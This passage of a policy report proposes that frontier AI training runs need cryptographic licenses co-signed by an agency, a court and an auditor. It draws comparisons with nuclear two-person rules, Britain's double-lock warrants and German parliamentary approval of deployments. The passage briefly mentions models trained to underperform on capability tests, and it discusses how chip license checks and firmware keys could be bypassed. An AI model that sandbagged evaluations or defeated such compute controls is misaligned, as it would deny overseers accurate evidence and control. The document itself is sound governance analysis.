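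| Means of enforcement | Ansari's rating | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider refuses service | Currently deployable | Does not reach a developer's own data center |
| Inspectors visit data centers | Currently deployable | Labor-intensive and not continuous |
| Cloud provider checks customers' identity | Near-term | Providers would have to coordinate |
| Chip counts its own operations | Requires research and development | No working prototype secure enough for regulation |
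| Chip stops without a valid license | Requires research and development | Years before enough chips have it |
| Several parties sign before a run starts | Speculative | No prototype, and no agreed way to choose signatories |

The cryptography is the least doubtful part, since cryptocurrency owners have used multisignatures for years. The extra delay should not matter much if machines do the signing and the keyholders take weeks to decide. The statute's default rule would determine what happens when a keyholder stays silent. The remaining doubts concern the management of the keys, the choice of signatories and the chips themselves.

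Petrie estimated in 2024 that engineers could build a firmware proof of concept in three months and that existing chips might support licensing within a year. Ansari cites a much slower estimate for chips that securely measure their own use, with 18 months to four years for development and another four years before enough of them are in service. Counting from April 2026, that means late 2031 at the earliest. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of the guarantee processor is feasible, but say that early versions may have to compromise on security. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), which drew on a workshop of specialists in hardware security, machine learning and policy, treats offline licensing as an option for the future. Nobody has yet shown that any of these designs would resist tampering.

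Nothing Congress was considering in late 2026 would make up for this. The closest measure, the Chip Security Act, is meant to stop the smuggling of advanced chips to China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 in March 2026, and Lau and colleagues reported on 1 December that lawmakers were still circulating versions of its language for the annual defense bill. The committee's text would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported chips, which could be as little as periodic audits at the customer's site, according to Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, a blog post that quotes the text at length. Any stronger mechanisms that Commerce found appropriate might not become mandatory for about four years. The bill does not require companies to include location tracking or remote shutdown, according to ZDNet Korea's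 *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026), which cites Bloomberg.

The bill covers only exported chips, and it requires tracking their location, not what anyone trains on them. It also leaves the decisions to one department. The semiconductor industry's trade association nevertheless called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Rep. Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could implement them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. A requirement that chips stop working without three branches' cooperation would presumably meet more resistance than location tracking has.

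Another export bill does involve two branches. Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) describes a proposal that would have Commerce license sales of certain chips and let Congress block a license by joint resolution. But the president can veto a joint resolution, so a determined president could usually still grant the license.

In the meantime, a data center's own software could check for the keyholders' signatures before assigning thousands of chips to one job. This would be easy to build and need no new chips, but it would depend on the operator's honesty. That is a reasonable starting point when the law can punish the operator. Ansari suggests a similar sequence for metering, starting with existing counters on chips for domestic regulation of cooperative providers and moving to sealed guarantee processors where regulators need more assurance.

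### What the permission covers

Petrie's clock-cycle license permits the use of a chip, whatever the chip is doing. He chose clock cycles partly because he only wanted to turn chips on or off. But data centers also run finished models for customers. If keyholders controlled every cycle, a court that withheld its signature to block a new model could also shut down unrelated services.

The permission should therefore attach to a training project, so someone has to distinguish training from other work. Software can do this from signs such as power use and network traffic. In one set of tests, it identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. Ansari notes that these results come from settings where the operator cooperates, and that training and ordinary use may become harder to tell apart.

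It is also unclear where a training project ends. In the main run, called pre-training, a language model learns to predict a large amount of text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and is trained to repeat what succeeded. They may also fine-tune the model on smaller, specialized datasets. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute used in pre-training, so a compute threshold applied to each run separately would miss it.

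Ansari also describes work by Pistillo and Villalobos on other ways capability can grow without a large new training run. Developers can train a smaller model to reproduce a larger one's abilities or expand a model after its initial training. They can also let a finished model use more compute on each answer, which involves no training.

A statute could deal with most of this by counting all the compute spent on a model and its derivatives, and requiring new approval whenever the total passed a certain level. Regulators would first have to agree on what counts as the same model, which Ansari reports becomes unclear when developers keep refining one system or combine several. Compute spent on answering questions needs a separate approval before release or large-scale internal use. The Sanders–Casar bill already provides for approval before release.

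Renewable licenses would let the keyholders test the partly trained model before they signed again, which would give them better evidence than a forecast. Petrie and colleagues suggest devices that require tests at regular intervals and halt training if the model exceeds a set capability level. They caution that a developer could train a model to underperform on the tests, and that preventing this is an unsolved problem.

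Each renewal is also another opportunity to block the run. With the invented error rates used earlier, a 2-of-3 rule wrongly refuses a safe run 2.8% of the time. If the keyholders made ten separate decisions, each with that chance of error, they would wrongly interrupt a safe run about 25% of the time. Under 3-of-3, the figure would be 96%. These numbers are too high, because keyholders who had approved a run once would probably approve it again, but more decisions would still mean more wrongful interruptions. It would be better to have the machines renew licenses automatically between a few planned reviews. With three decisions instead of ten, the 2-of-3 figure falls to about 8%.

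### Judging a run without seeing its secrets

Some of the facts the keyholders need are numbers, and technology may eventually let a developer prove them without revealing much else. A guarantee processor could certify that training a model took fewer than a given number of operations, without disclosing the exact figure or the method. Keyholders could learn a model's test scores in the same way, without access to the model.

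Part of the necessary hardware already exists. The H100 has a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of the processor that is meant to keep code and data private even from the machine's owner. But Ansari says current versions do not work for jobs that span several chips, and a frontier run uses thousands. Baker and colleagues propose small "trusted clusters" that both the developer and the inspectors have secured, where inspectors could check the developer's account of its computing. Many of the technologies in their paper do not exist yet or have not been seriously tested.

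Proof of a test score also does not settle whether the run should go ahead, as Baker and colleagues say of their own proposals. Even if inspectors verified that a model scored below some limit on a test of dangerous abilities, someone would still have to decide whether the test measures the danger. A keyholder needs to understand the test and something about the model to decide that.

For now, the law would have to protect confidential information. Courts already handle trade secrets through sealed filings and closed hearings, and a statute could add criminal penalties for leaks. The auditor could see everything, including code and training data, and the agency could see the test results and security arrangements. The court and the legislators would read a written assessment and could question the auditor and the developer in private.

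Giving only one auditor access limits the number of people who could leak a secret. It would also make the court and the legislators depend on that auditor's account, which is a reason to give a second auditor equal access. The developer would have to trust one more outsider, but that seems a reasonable condition for permission to train a model that could cause a catastrophe.

### Who holds the machines and who makes the keys

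In all of these designs, the developer or its cloud provider can keep physical control of the machines. Whoever controls the building can stop a run at any time by cutting the power. The signatures can prevent a run that too few keyholders approved, but they cannot keep an approved run going if the government sends police to close the data center. The developer would then have to ask a judge for help, and the judge would depend on the executive to obey the ruling.

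If the government itself ran the data center, the executive would control the machines, the guards and the inspectors, and the other branches' keys would be almost the only thing that could stop an unapproved run. An auditor or a legislature would at least need its own staff on site.

The keyholders should also generate their own private keys, so that nobody else has a copy. Petrie recommends storing keys in hardware security modules, devices that sign messages without releasing the key. With threshold signatures, the keyholders can create their shares jointly. If one office created the key and handed out the shares, it would have seen the whole key and could sign alone.

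The Clipper chip, which the Clinton administration proposed in 1993, would have encrypted phone calls while letting investigators obtain the key to each phone. Two agencies would each have held half of the key, but both belonged to the executive branch. A researcher at AT&T revealed a serious design flaw in 1994, and only one commercial phone ever included the chip. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* uses Clipper as a warning against building controls into chips.

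Keys can also be lost. If every key were destroyed, the chips would stop permanently, so Petrie recommends several encrypted backups in different places. Under a 2-of-3 rule, if one key were lost, the other two would be enough without a backup.

The chipmaker has a less obvious power over who can approve a license, because the chip has to store the public keys it accepts. In Petrie's 2024 design, the keys are in firmware that the chipmaker signs. Whoever can issue new firmware can replace the keyholders, so a firmware update should need the same signatures as a license. The guarantee processor raises the same issue, since Petrie and colleagues suggest that it might have to install an update every three months for the chip to keep working.

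Petrie's 2025 design fixes the public keys in the chip's circuits, where no update can change them. If Congress later changed the list of keyholders, the change might have to wait for a new generation of chips. The public would also have to trust the design and the factory. Petrie recommends that auditors check the final design and take apart a sample of finished chips. In his 2024 paper, he argued that chipmakers should not decide who gets a license, because they have a commercial interest in the outcome.

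Chipmakers may not be independent of the president either. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November 2026, and the board reinstated him 11 days later after President Trump lobbied it directly, according to Lau and colleagues. Nothing suggests that this influence extends to the company's firmware, but if it did, a president might change which signatures the chips accept without gaining control of any keyholder.

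## Does the two-person rule for nuclear weapons carry over?

Writers on compute controls have borrowed the idea of shared keys from nuclear weapons. Ansari likens the joint signing of training runs to a nuclear "two-person rule", and Sastry and colleagues cite permissive action links, which are coded locks on weapons. Both safeguards protect the president's control of nuclear weapons against people lower in the chain of command. A rule requiring several branches to agree on AI training would have to restrain the president as well.

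### Two people and a weapon

In the US military, at least two authorized people must be present during any operation with a nuclear weapon or certain designated components. The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014) requires them to know the relevant safety and security rules and to be able to detect an incorrect or unauthorized procedure in the task at hand. They must also be certified as reliable enough to work near the weapons. The Department of Defense handbook chapter *Nuclear Surety* lists a security investigation, a medical evaluation and an interview among the steps for certification. Supervisors then re-evaluate people for as long as they hold the job.

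The rule covers routine maintenance as well as launch. Under the U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013), units mark out "no-lone zones" where nobody may work alone. Being alone in a zone with the opportunity to tamper with a weapon is a violation, even if the person touches nothing. Each member of a team must act at once to stop an unauthorized act by the other. In missile silos, the equipment also enforces the rule, because a launch takes two keys that are too far apart for one person to turn both, according to *Two-man rule*, an online reference page from The President and the Bomb.

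The rule has exceptions. One person may work alone if a safety rule for that particular weapon system allows it, or if an emergency immediately threatens people or the weapon. Even in an emergency, nobody may use a weapon without a valid, authenticated order.

A permissive action link is a device that prevents anyone from arming or launching a weapon until someone enters the right code. The official definition doesn't specify how many people must enter the code. The Department of Defense lists the device under "use control" and the two-person rule under "procedural security". U.S. Air Force doctrine classes the device as a mechanical system and the rule as a way of monitoring personnel.

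Sastry and colleagues conflate permissive action links with the two-person rule when they describe the links as locks that need several authorized people to open. However, according to Nuclear Weapon Archive, an unofficial website, the locks need two different codes at nearly the same time, which it calls the "two man rule" principle. Little about the locks is public, so this may be true of some of them. Ansari's comparison with launch protocols is closer because launch crews do work in pairs, but they carry out an order that someone else has already given.

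A chip that stops working without a license is like a permissive action link, the coded lock on a nuclear weapon. A lock by itself gives more power to whoever issues the codes or licenses. As with the two-person rule, a second person has to agree only if the license requires several signatures.

### Whom the rule restrains

A missile crew cannot launch without a code from outside, which the military sends once the president has authorized a strike. The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024) calls the president the "sole authority" for using nuclear weapons, and it defines deliberate unauthorized use to include any nuclear detonation that the president has not authorized. Under that definition, even a reckless order from the president counts as authorized.

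According to the Congressional Research Service, the president can order a nuclear launch without the agreement of military leaders or Congress, and neither can overrule the order. General Mark Milley, then the country's most senior military officer, told Congress in 2021 that he was in the "chain of communication" for a launch but not in the chain of command. His role was to help confirm that the order came from the president and to make sure the president understood its implications. Officers are required to obey only legal orders, which provides some check, but the Service expects doubts about legality to lead to consultations and a changed order more often than to a refusal.

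Sole authority began partly as a restraint on subordinates. Knight-Boyle (2025), in *All the King's Weapons*, shows that the secretary of war and the army chief of staff approved the directive to bomb Hiroshima, and that President Truman had little part in preparing it. She thinks this is probably a major reason he took control of nuclear use in August 1945. The National Security Council wrote sole authority into policy in 1948.

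The two-person rule extends the same control down to the people who handle the weapons. Both members of a team answer to the same command, and both have a duty to carry out a valid order. A concurrence rule needs a second person who can refuse a valid order, but the command would consider such a person a defect in the system.

### A second consent for first use

Reformers have tried to extend the two-person rule to the president. Knight-Boyle reports that in polling published in 2023, 61% of Americans said they were uncomfortable with the president's sole authority to order a nuclear strike. Critics in Congress and outside government generally accept that a president facing incoming missiles would have no time to consult anyone, so their proposals concern first use, which means a nuclear strike before an enemy has used nuclear weapons against the United States or its allies.

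In a 2018 article in *Foreign Affairs*, the political scientist Richard Betts and the law professor Matthew Waxman proposed that two officials certify an order for first use before the military carries it out. The secretary of defense would certify that the order came from the president, and the attorney general would certify that it was legal, but neither would be asked whether the strike was wise.

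In the terms used earlier, this is a 3-of-3 rule in which one keyholder appoints the other two and can dismiss them. In October 1973, President Nixon wanted to fire the Watergate prosecutor. His attorney general and deputy attorney general refused and left office, and the next official in line fired the prosecutor that same evening. A president determined to launch might also replace officials who refused until one agreed, though this would take time and alert other people. The plan would probably work better against an impulsive president than against one who had prepared.

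The Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act, sponsored by Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu, both Democrats, would involve another branch by forbidding a first strike unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorized the strike. They have introduced versions since 2016, most recently in 2025, and none has become law. Congress last declared war in 1942, so the requirement would come close to a ban on first use. It would also give officers a clear reason to refuse, because an order without the declaration would be illegal. Another bill listed by the Congressional Research Service would only require the secretary of defense to notify Congress before carrying out such an order, without giving Congress the power to block it.

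The main objection to all such proposals is that they would slow the decision. Missiles from Russia could reach the United States in about 30 minutes, and missiles from submarines near the coast in about half that time. Some analysts estimate that the president would have less than 10 minutes to decide. Each additional official is also another person to contact, and even one can be hard to reach. After a gunman shot President Reagan in 1981, hospital staff threw away the clothes that held his nuclear codes, and the FBI recovered the codes from a trash can.

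However, the 10-minute estimate applies to an attack already under way, and both first-use proposals leave the president free to respond to one. In most other cases the president would have longer. The hard case is when an enemy seems about to launch. The Markey–Lieu bill would require a declaration of war before the president could strike first, and getting one could take too long. The warning could also be wrong, as several were during the Cold War.

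Opponents also worry about deterrence. The United States has never promised not to use nuclear weapons first, and an adversary might take the threat of first use less seriously if Congress had to agree. The reply is that the threat to retaliate would remain, because submarines can survive an attack and strike back later. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War*, defenders of the present system make the same point when critics say the system pushes presidents into hasty decisions.

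The deterrence objection is strongest against the Markey–Lieu bill, because Congress would have to debate a strike in view of the enemy. It is much weaker against Betts and Waxman's proposal, under which two officials could certify a lawful order quickly and in secret. But they could do so because they work for the president, which also makes their consent a weaker check.

### Where a training run is easier to control

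There is much more time to deliberate over a training run than over a nuclear launch. The 10^26-operation run described earlier would take eleven weeks, after months of planning. A court could hear witnesses before it began, and legislators could read an assessment. The main objection to congressional control of a launch is that Congress would deliberate too slowly, and that objection hardly applies to training.

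The keyholders could also stop a training run halfway through by letting its licenses expire, whereas nobody can call back a ballistic missile. By then, though, the model could already have caused damage, or someone could have copied it.

Not starting a training run is usually the safer choice. People who work on nuclear weapons have an "always/never rule", under which a weapon must always work when the president orders it and never detonate otherwise. Requiring a second person's consent makes "never" easier to achieve and "always" harder. Training has no close equivalent of "always". If the keyholders wrongly refuse a run, the developer loses time and money but can apply again. A delay matters more if a hostile country is training a comparable model, though even then the harm from waiting builds up over weeks or months.

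Keyholders for AI training would also get more practice than keyholders for nuclear launches. The United States has used nuclear weapons in war only in August 1945, so nobody could know whether requiring a second consent for launch worked until a president tried to launch. Developers would apply for frontier training runs regularly, so keyholders could learn from earlier decisions, and outsiders could see whether one company always got approval faster than another.

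People who make the same kind of decision often can become careless, though. To counter this, the military inspects nuclear units at least every 24 months and stages mock attacks on its own guards. A concurrence statute could adapt the mock attacks by having an inspector occasionally submit a fake application with a serious flaw to see which keyholders notice it.

### Where it is harder

The two-person rule is a 2-of-2 rule, so each person has a veto. This causes little trouble in a weapons bunker, because an airman who stops a partner from opening a panel only delays a repair, and their commander can send someone else. A veto over a rival's training run could be worth billions of dollars to a competitor, so people would try to buy it or take it over. Branches of government would also have no common commander who could replace a branch that blocked a run for bad reasons, and creating one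 would give a single office the control that the rule is meant to divide.

Neither nuclear reform helps with this problem, because both guard only against abusive launch orders. The officials in Betts and Waxman's proposal, or Congress under the Markey–Lieu bill, could stop a launch that the president wanted, but nobody could order one that the president refused. With training runs, refusal can also be an abuse. Under a 2-of-3 rule, a court and an auditor could authorize a run that the president's agency opposed, and nuclear practice offers no precedent for that.

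The keyholders would also find it harder to check one another. Both members of a nuclear team know the task and have written procedures for each step, so either can see when the other does something wrong. No such procedures exist for deciding whether an untrained model will be dangerous. The attorney general in Betts and Waxman's plan has an easier job, because the question is a legal one.

Requiring several branches to agree also demands more independence than the two-person rule does. The two-person rule assumes that two screened people are unlikely to go wrong in the same way at the same time, and it doesn't need them to have different superiors. It does restrict who can work together, and these restrictions are worth copying. The U.S. Air Force did not allow two people with only interim certification to form a team, or a guard controlling entry to a zone to team up with someone inside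 it. The Department of Defense also bars people with access to certain secrets about defeating a weapon's protections from any two-person team that may have access to a weapon.

By the same logic, engineers who know how to bypass a chip's license check should not handle a keyholder's private key. A statute could also bar an agency and an auditor it accredits from authorizing a run as the only two approvers. Under a 2-of-3 rule, though, that would give the court a veto over every run, so an independently chosen auditor is still the better solution.

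Another difference is that the US military guards its nuclear weapons and controls access to them, whereas companies own much of the computing power used for frontier training. A launch is also a single event, clearly distinct from routine work, while it is often unclear where a training project ends.

The two-person rule itself would be most useful inside the data center and the keyholders' own offices, where the danger is still a rogue insider. No employee should be able to copy a model's weights, replace the chips' firmware or operate a signing machine alone. The rule would protect the keyholders' decision from rogue subordinates, as it now protects the president's.

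## How have existing two-branch approvals worked?

Britain and Germany both require one branch of government to get another's consent for certain decisions. A British minister who wants to let an intelligence agency listen to someone's phone calls needs a senior judge's approval, and a German government that wants to send armed soldiers abroad needs parliament's. Neither arrangement concerns AI, but both have existed long enough to show how often the judge or parliament refuses. The record of the two officers who launch a missile isn't evidence of how approvals between branches work, because both officers answer to the same commander.

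### The British double lock

The *Investigatory Powers Act 2016* governs how British agencies and police forces intercept communications, hack into phones and computers, and collect personal data in bulk. Its most intrusive powers require a "double lock", in which a minister decides to issue a warrant and a Judicial Commissioner must approve that decision before the warrant takes effect. The commissioners are serving or retired senior judges, appointed by the prime minister for three-year terms on the recommendation of the justice minister and the country's top judges. *Independent Review of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016* (Anderson, 2023) traces the idea to 2015, when Anderson recommended independent judicial authorization and a panel at the Royal United Services Institute, a defense think tank, built on this to propose the double lock.

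The agency writes the application, and officials in the minister's department question it before the minister sees it. The minister must conclude that the warrant is necessary, for example for national security, and that the intrusion is proportionate to what the agency hopes to learn. The commissioner then reviews both conclusions under the principles of judicial review, by which a judge asks whether an official reached a decision lawfully and on proper reasoning, not whether the judge would have decided the same way. The Act also requires commissioners to review the conclusions carefully enough to meet its privacy duties. If a commissioner refuses, the minister can ask the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who heads the others, to decide instead.

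In an urgent case the warrant takes effect at once. The minister must tell a commissioner, who has until the end of the third working day after the day of issue to approve or refuse it. If the commissioner refuses, the warrant lapses and the agency must stop as soon as it can, but whatever it did before then remains lawful. The commissioner can order the agency to destroy what it collected.

This procedure is used regularly. IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025), from the office that supports the commissioners, reports that 264 of 3,058 warrants for targeted interception were urgent. Of the 3,028 warrants for hacking, which the Act calls "equipment interference", 565 were urgent, or nearly one in five.

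### Thirteen refusals in a year

The table combines figures from that report with those in IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Annual Report 2022*. Commissioners approved every application they did not refuse.

| Type of application | Considered in 2022 | Refused in 2022 | Considered in 2024 | Refused in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted interception | 4,574 | 0 | 3,059 | 1 |
| Targeted hacking | 5,327 | 4 | 3,036 | 8 |
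| Bulk interception, communications data and hacking | 70 | 0 | 80 | 0 |
| Bulk personal datasets | 188 | 0 | 159 | 1 |
| Keeping legally privileged material | 102 | 2 | 144 | 3 |

In 2024 commissioners refused nine of 6,095 applications for targeted interception or hacking, about one in 680. Even fewer refusals overruled a minister, because police chiefs issue the hacking warrants for their own forces. The only refusals that certainly overruled a minister were one for interception and one for a dataset.

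In its *Publication of Investigatory Powers Commissioner's 2023 Annual Report* (2025), IPCO took its few refusals as a sign that agencies prepare their applications carefully and that commissioners review them rigorously. Careful preparation would keep refusals low, but commissioners who approved everything would too, so the low number is not evidence of rigorous review.

What happens before the decision is better evidence than the number of refusals. In 2022 commissioners asked for clarification in 88 cases, and most of these ended with the applicant supplying more information or revising the application. Applicants withdrew 12 applications or no longer needed a decision on them, seven of them after a commissioner asked questions. Including those seven and the six refusals, commissioners stopped 13 applications that year, only about one in 800.

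Commissioners also encourage agencies to brief them on novel or contentious plans well before applying. They or IPCO's experts then give a non-binding view that the agency can take into account, according to IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Annual Report 2019*. The agency may therefore revise or drop an application that would have failed. The minister's officials also question most novel and contentious requests and cut warrants that cover several people down to the minimum scope, according to IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Annual Report 2020*.

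Judicial commissioners began approving interception warrants in the second half of 2018. If the commissioners had deterred many weak applications, the number of warrants should have dropped then. Agencies obtained between about 3,000 and 3,650 of these warrants a year from 2015 to 2021, with no visible drop. The comparison is rough because the threats agencies face also changed over those years, but it doesn't suggest a large deterrent effect.

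A refusal rate can be misleading, because reviewers can read applications closely and still refuse almost none. IPCO's own staff, without a minister, decide most requests for communications data, which covers who contacted whom and when but usually not what they said. In 2024 they made 320,539 decisions and rejected 65 applications, an even lower rate than the commissioners', but they sent back 29,129, about one in eleven, for the applicant to rework. The commissioners sought outside clarification in only 93 of roughly 7,200 cases that year. Ministers' officials check those cases first, but that may not account for all of the difference.

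The commissioners' objections have mostly concerned how precisely a warrant describes its targets. In 2019 they refused several police applications to hack the devices of a whole group, because the police had described the group in general terms without showing why they could not name its members. IPCO said the refusals did not generally mean that the police had misused the power or that the hacking was unnecessary. Naming the targets matters because it stops the police from adding others.

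Under an agreement with the United States, British agencies can ask American companies for stored messages, some of them years old. MI5, the domestic security agency, argued that commissioners needed to consider only whether it was justified in targeting a person. IPCO disagreed and used its statutory powers to make every agency state the period that its requests for stored data would cover, so that commissioners could judge whether the intrusion was excessive. MI5 started to change its procedures toward the end of 2024. The requirement affects every such request, but it does not show up in the statistics as a refusal.

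The record on bulk warrants is less encouraging. Each one lists the "operational purposes" for which analysts may examine the data. The vast majority list every available purpose, and nobody has ever applied to modify one. IPCO suspects some descriptions may be too general, but accepts that agencies may need the breadth to respond quickly to a crisis. Commissioners approved all 150 bulk interception, communications data and hacking warrants they considered in 2022 and 2024.

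This suggests that the commissioners make warrants narrower and better explained but seldom stop ministers from doing what they have decided to do.

### What the commissioners see

A commissioner bases the decision on the file that the agency and the minister's officials have prepared, and no opposing lawyer challenges it. IPCO's inspectors can check afterwards whether the file was accurate by visiting the agencies and reading their records, but only if the agencies hand the records over.

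In November 2023, IPCO's inspectors at the Foreign Office noticed that some applications for operations abroad referred to documents the inspectors had not seen. The department refused to provide them, and in July 2024 the foreign secretary upheld the refusal, saying they were outside IPCO's remit. No public authority had refused the commissioner a document before. After a change of government, the commissioner formally demanded the documents under his power to compel disclosure, and the new foreign secretary released them in September, ten months after the inspection. These operations fall under an older law without a double lock, but the foreign secretary also issues warrants that need a commissioner's approval.

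Courts have received false information as well as incomplete information. In 2025 the UK prime minister directed the Investigatory Powers Commissioner to investigate how the High Court and a specialist tribunal came to receive false evidence in a case about an MI5 agent, according to the commissioner's office (IPCO). A judge who relies on an agency's account may not learn for years that it was false.

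The commissioners also have limited time and money. Since October 2024 there have been 13 of them, each working 80 days a year. At 2024 volumes, each would review about seven requests per working day, on top of their other duties. The home secretary, who issues many of the warrants, also sets IPCO's budget, and cut it by about 4% for 2025/26, to £15.31 million.

The commissioners get technical advice from outside the agencies, through a Technology Advisory Panel of experts from universities, government and industry. In 2024, panel members joined inspections at MI5, GCHQ (the signals intelligence agency) and several police forces.

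### German soldiers abroad

Germany's rule comes from a July 1994 decision by the Federal Constitutional Court in a group of cases about German forces in NATO and United Nations operations, including those in the former Yugoslavia. The court held that the constitution permits such missions, but that the government must get the approval of the Bundestag, the directly elected house of parliament, normally in advance. A simple majority is enough. The court left the details to legislation, which parliament passed as the Parliamentary Participation Act (*Parlamentsbeteiligungsgesetz*) of 2005.

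The German government starts the process by sending the Bundestag a request to deploy soldiers. The request must state the mission, the area, the legal basis, the maximum number of soldiers, their capabilities, the planned duration and the cost (Bundesministerium der Justiz und für Verbraucherschutz 2012). The Bundestag can accept or reject the request but cannot amend it. The *Begründung Parlamentsbeteiligungsgesetz*, the official reasons for the bill, gives the aim as informing members as fully as possible without encroaching on the executive's own power to decide. Under O'Keefe's proposal for government AI, by contrast, Congress could rewrite the president's request.

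Small deployments follow a simplified procedure. It covers reconnaissance teams that carry weapons only for self-defense, and individual soldiers on exchange with allied forces or serving in a UN, NATO or EU operation. The government circulates the request to members, and approval is automatic unless a parliamentary group or 5% of members demand a full debate within seven days. The government can also use this procedure to extend a mission whose terms have not changed. An opposition party can therefore force a debate and a vote, but it needs a majority to stop the deployment.

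The German government may deploy soldiers before the Bundestag approves if there is no time to wait, or if a public debate would endanger people the soldiers are about to rescue. It must inform the Bundestag before and during the operation and request approval without delay. If the Bundestag refuses, the mission must end, according to the version of the law in the Bundestag's web archive. This power is of little use when a mission takes only a day. In February 2011, German soldiers evacuated people from Libya, and the government never sought a vote. The Constitutional Court accepted this in 2015 because the operation had ended before the Bundestag could have voted, but it held that the government must report fully on such operations.

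Since 1994 German governments have made well over a hundred requests, many of them to renew existing missions, and the Bundestag does not appear to have rejected any. This is unsurprising in a parliamentary system, because the chancellor holds office with the support of a majority in the Bundestag, and that same majority votes on the mission. Levinson and Pildes worried about American elections that give one party control of both branches, but for a German government with a majority, controlling both is normal.

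The Bundestag's check on military deployments works mostly inside the governing coalition. In November 2001, some members of Chancellor Gerhard Schröder's coalition objected to his plan to contribute up to 3,900 soldiers to the American-led campaign after the September 11 attacks. He tied the deployment to a vote of confidence, so a defeat could have ended his government. The Bundestag approved the deployment by 336 votes to 326, two votes more than he needed. Much of the opposition supported the mission but voted against him because of the confidence question.

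Even if the legislature never rejects a request, the need for a vote may affect what the government asks for. A mandate sets a troop ceiling, a defined area and usually an end date, so a government that wants to exceed those limits has to return to the legislature and publicly justify the change. Because members cannot amend a request, ministers have good reason to check what their coalition will accept before submitting it. It is unknown how many deployments they have dropped or scaled down as a result, since requests that are never made are not recorded.

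The executive also decides whether a deployment needs approval. In 2003 German crews flew in NATO surveillance aircraft over Turkey as the war in neighboring Iraq began. The government treated the flights as routine alliance defense and did not ask the Bundestag for approval. The Constitutional Court did not rule until 2008 that the government should have asked.

### When Congress does not respond

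Before American companies can export nuclear reactors, major reactor parts or reactor fuel, the president must conclude an agreement with the receiving country under section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act. Congress reviews each agreement but does not have to vote on it. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries* describes two review periods, totaling 90 days of continuous session.

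The agreement takes effect unless both houses of Congress pass a joint resolution of disapproval. The president can veto that resolution, so opponents usually need two-thirds of each house. Congress has never stopped an agreement this way, but it has imposed conditions. In 1985 it let an agreement with China take effect but barred exports until the president certified certain facts about China's conduct, which no president did until 1998.

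Congress's silence counts as approval only if the review period runs its full length. The count leaves out recesses of more than three days and ends when a Congress adjourns for the last time. When President Bush submitted an agreement with Russia in 2008, the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Cooperation Agreement with Russia* calculated that 8 September would be only the 59th day, and that Congress might hold its final adjournment on the 77th. Bush withdrew the agreement that September, after Russia's war with Georgia. President Obama resubmitted it in 2010, and it took effect the following January without a vote of approval.

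The same law reverses the default for riskier agreements. If the president exempts a country from the usual conditions for preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, the agreement needs a joint resolution of approval, so it cannot take effect if Congress does nothing. Congress also required its own approval for cooperation with India, which does not meet the usual conditions, and gave that approval in 2008. Lawfare's *Civil Nuclear Cooperation Through 123 Agreements* reports that the prospect of an agreement with Saudi Arabia more recently led some lawmakers to propose requiring an affirmative vote on every agreement. They feared that the Saudi government might use what it learned to build nuclear weapons.

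### What this means for training runs

In all three cases the executive acts first and the other body can only block the action, so no judge or legislature can authorize something the executive opposes. The cases are therefore evidence about whether a second branch can stop a bad authorization, but not about whether it can prevent a president from blocking a rival's training run.

Requiring a court's authorization may add much less protection than a fully independent second judgment would. With the invented error rates used earlier, an agency and a court that judged independently and both had to agree would let a dangerous run through with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. Suppose instead that the court refused one in 680 of the runs the agency had approved, as British commissioners do with warrants, and that its refusals had nothing to do with danger. The probability would fall only from 0.2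 to about 0.1997. The true effect presumably lies in between, since agencies take more care when they know that a judge will read the file, but we can't tell where from the published figures.

Bulk warrants are the closest British equivalent of frontier training runs, because they are few, broad and technical. The lack of refusals in 150 cases does not prove that the commissioners are deferential, because commissioners who refused one such warrant in a hundred would still approve 150 in a row about 22% of the time. Training runs would produce even less data. If keyholders received 20 applications a year and refused as rarely as the commissioners do, the first refusal would take about 34 years on average.

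A concurrence statute should therefore make keyholders publish more than their votes. They could report how many applications they returned, what developers changed, and how many applications developers withdrew after questions. The fake applications suggested in the previous section, each with a planted flaw, would test the keyholders directly. The British figures make the case for these tests much stronger.

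Early consultation is more valuable for a training run than for a wiretap because of what a run costs. A developer that has already secured 50,000 chips would lose a lot if refused, and keyholders would know this when they voted. A developer that asks before it commits the money can still change its plans. But keyholders who helped shape an application in private may find it awkward to reject it later, so they should publish their advice along with the decision.

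Germany's list of required facts would transfer easily to AI training runs. An application could state the maximum number of operations, the site, the purpose and the end date, and going outside any of these limits would require a new vote. The flights over Turkey show that the executive should not decide whether the rule applies, which is another reason to use a compute threshold.

The double lock is a poor model for a court's decision about a training run, because commissioners review a minister's conclusions and have little need to predict anything themselves. A court that only checked whether an agency had reasoned properly would catch an agency that ignored the evidence, but it would probably miss an honest mistake by the agency's experts. A judge who must also decide whether the risk is acceptable needs technical advisers, as the commissioners have, and tests run by someone other than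 the agency.

A court or legislature would also need a way to obtain documents quickly. The Foreign Office took ten months to hand over a few papers, and an eleven-week training run would have finished by then. The statute could start the decision period only when every keyholder has confirmed that the file is complete. That would stop an agency from getting a run approved by withholding documents, but it could still block a run that way, so the developer should be able to send its file straight to the court and the auditor.

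## What does the United States Constitution allow?

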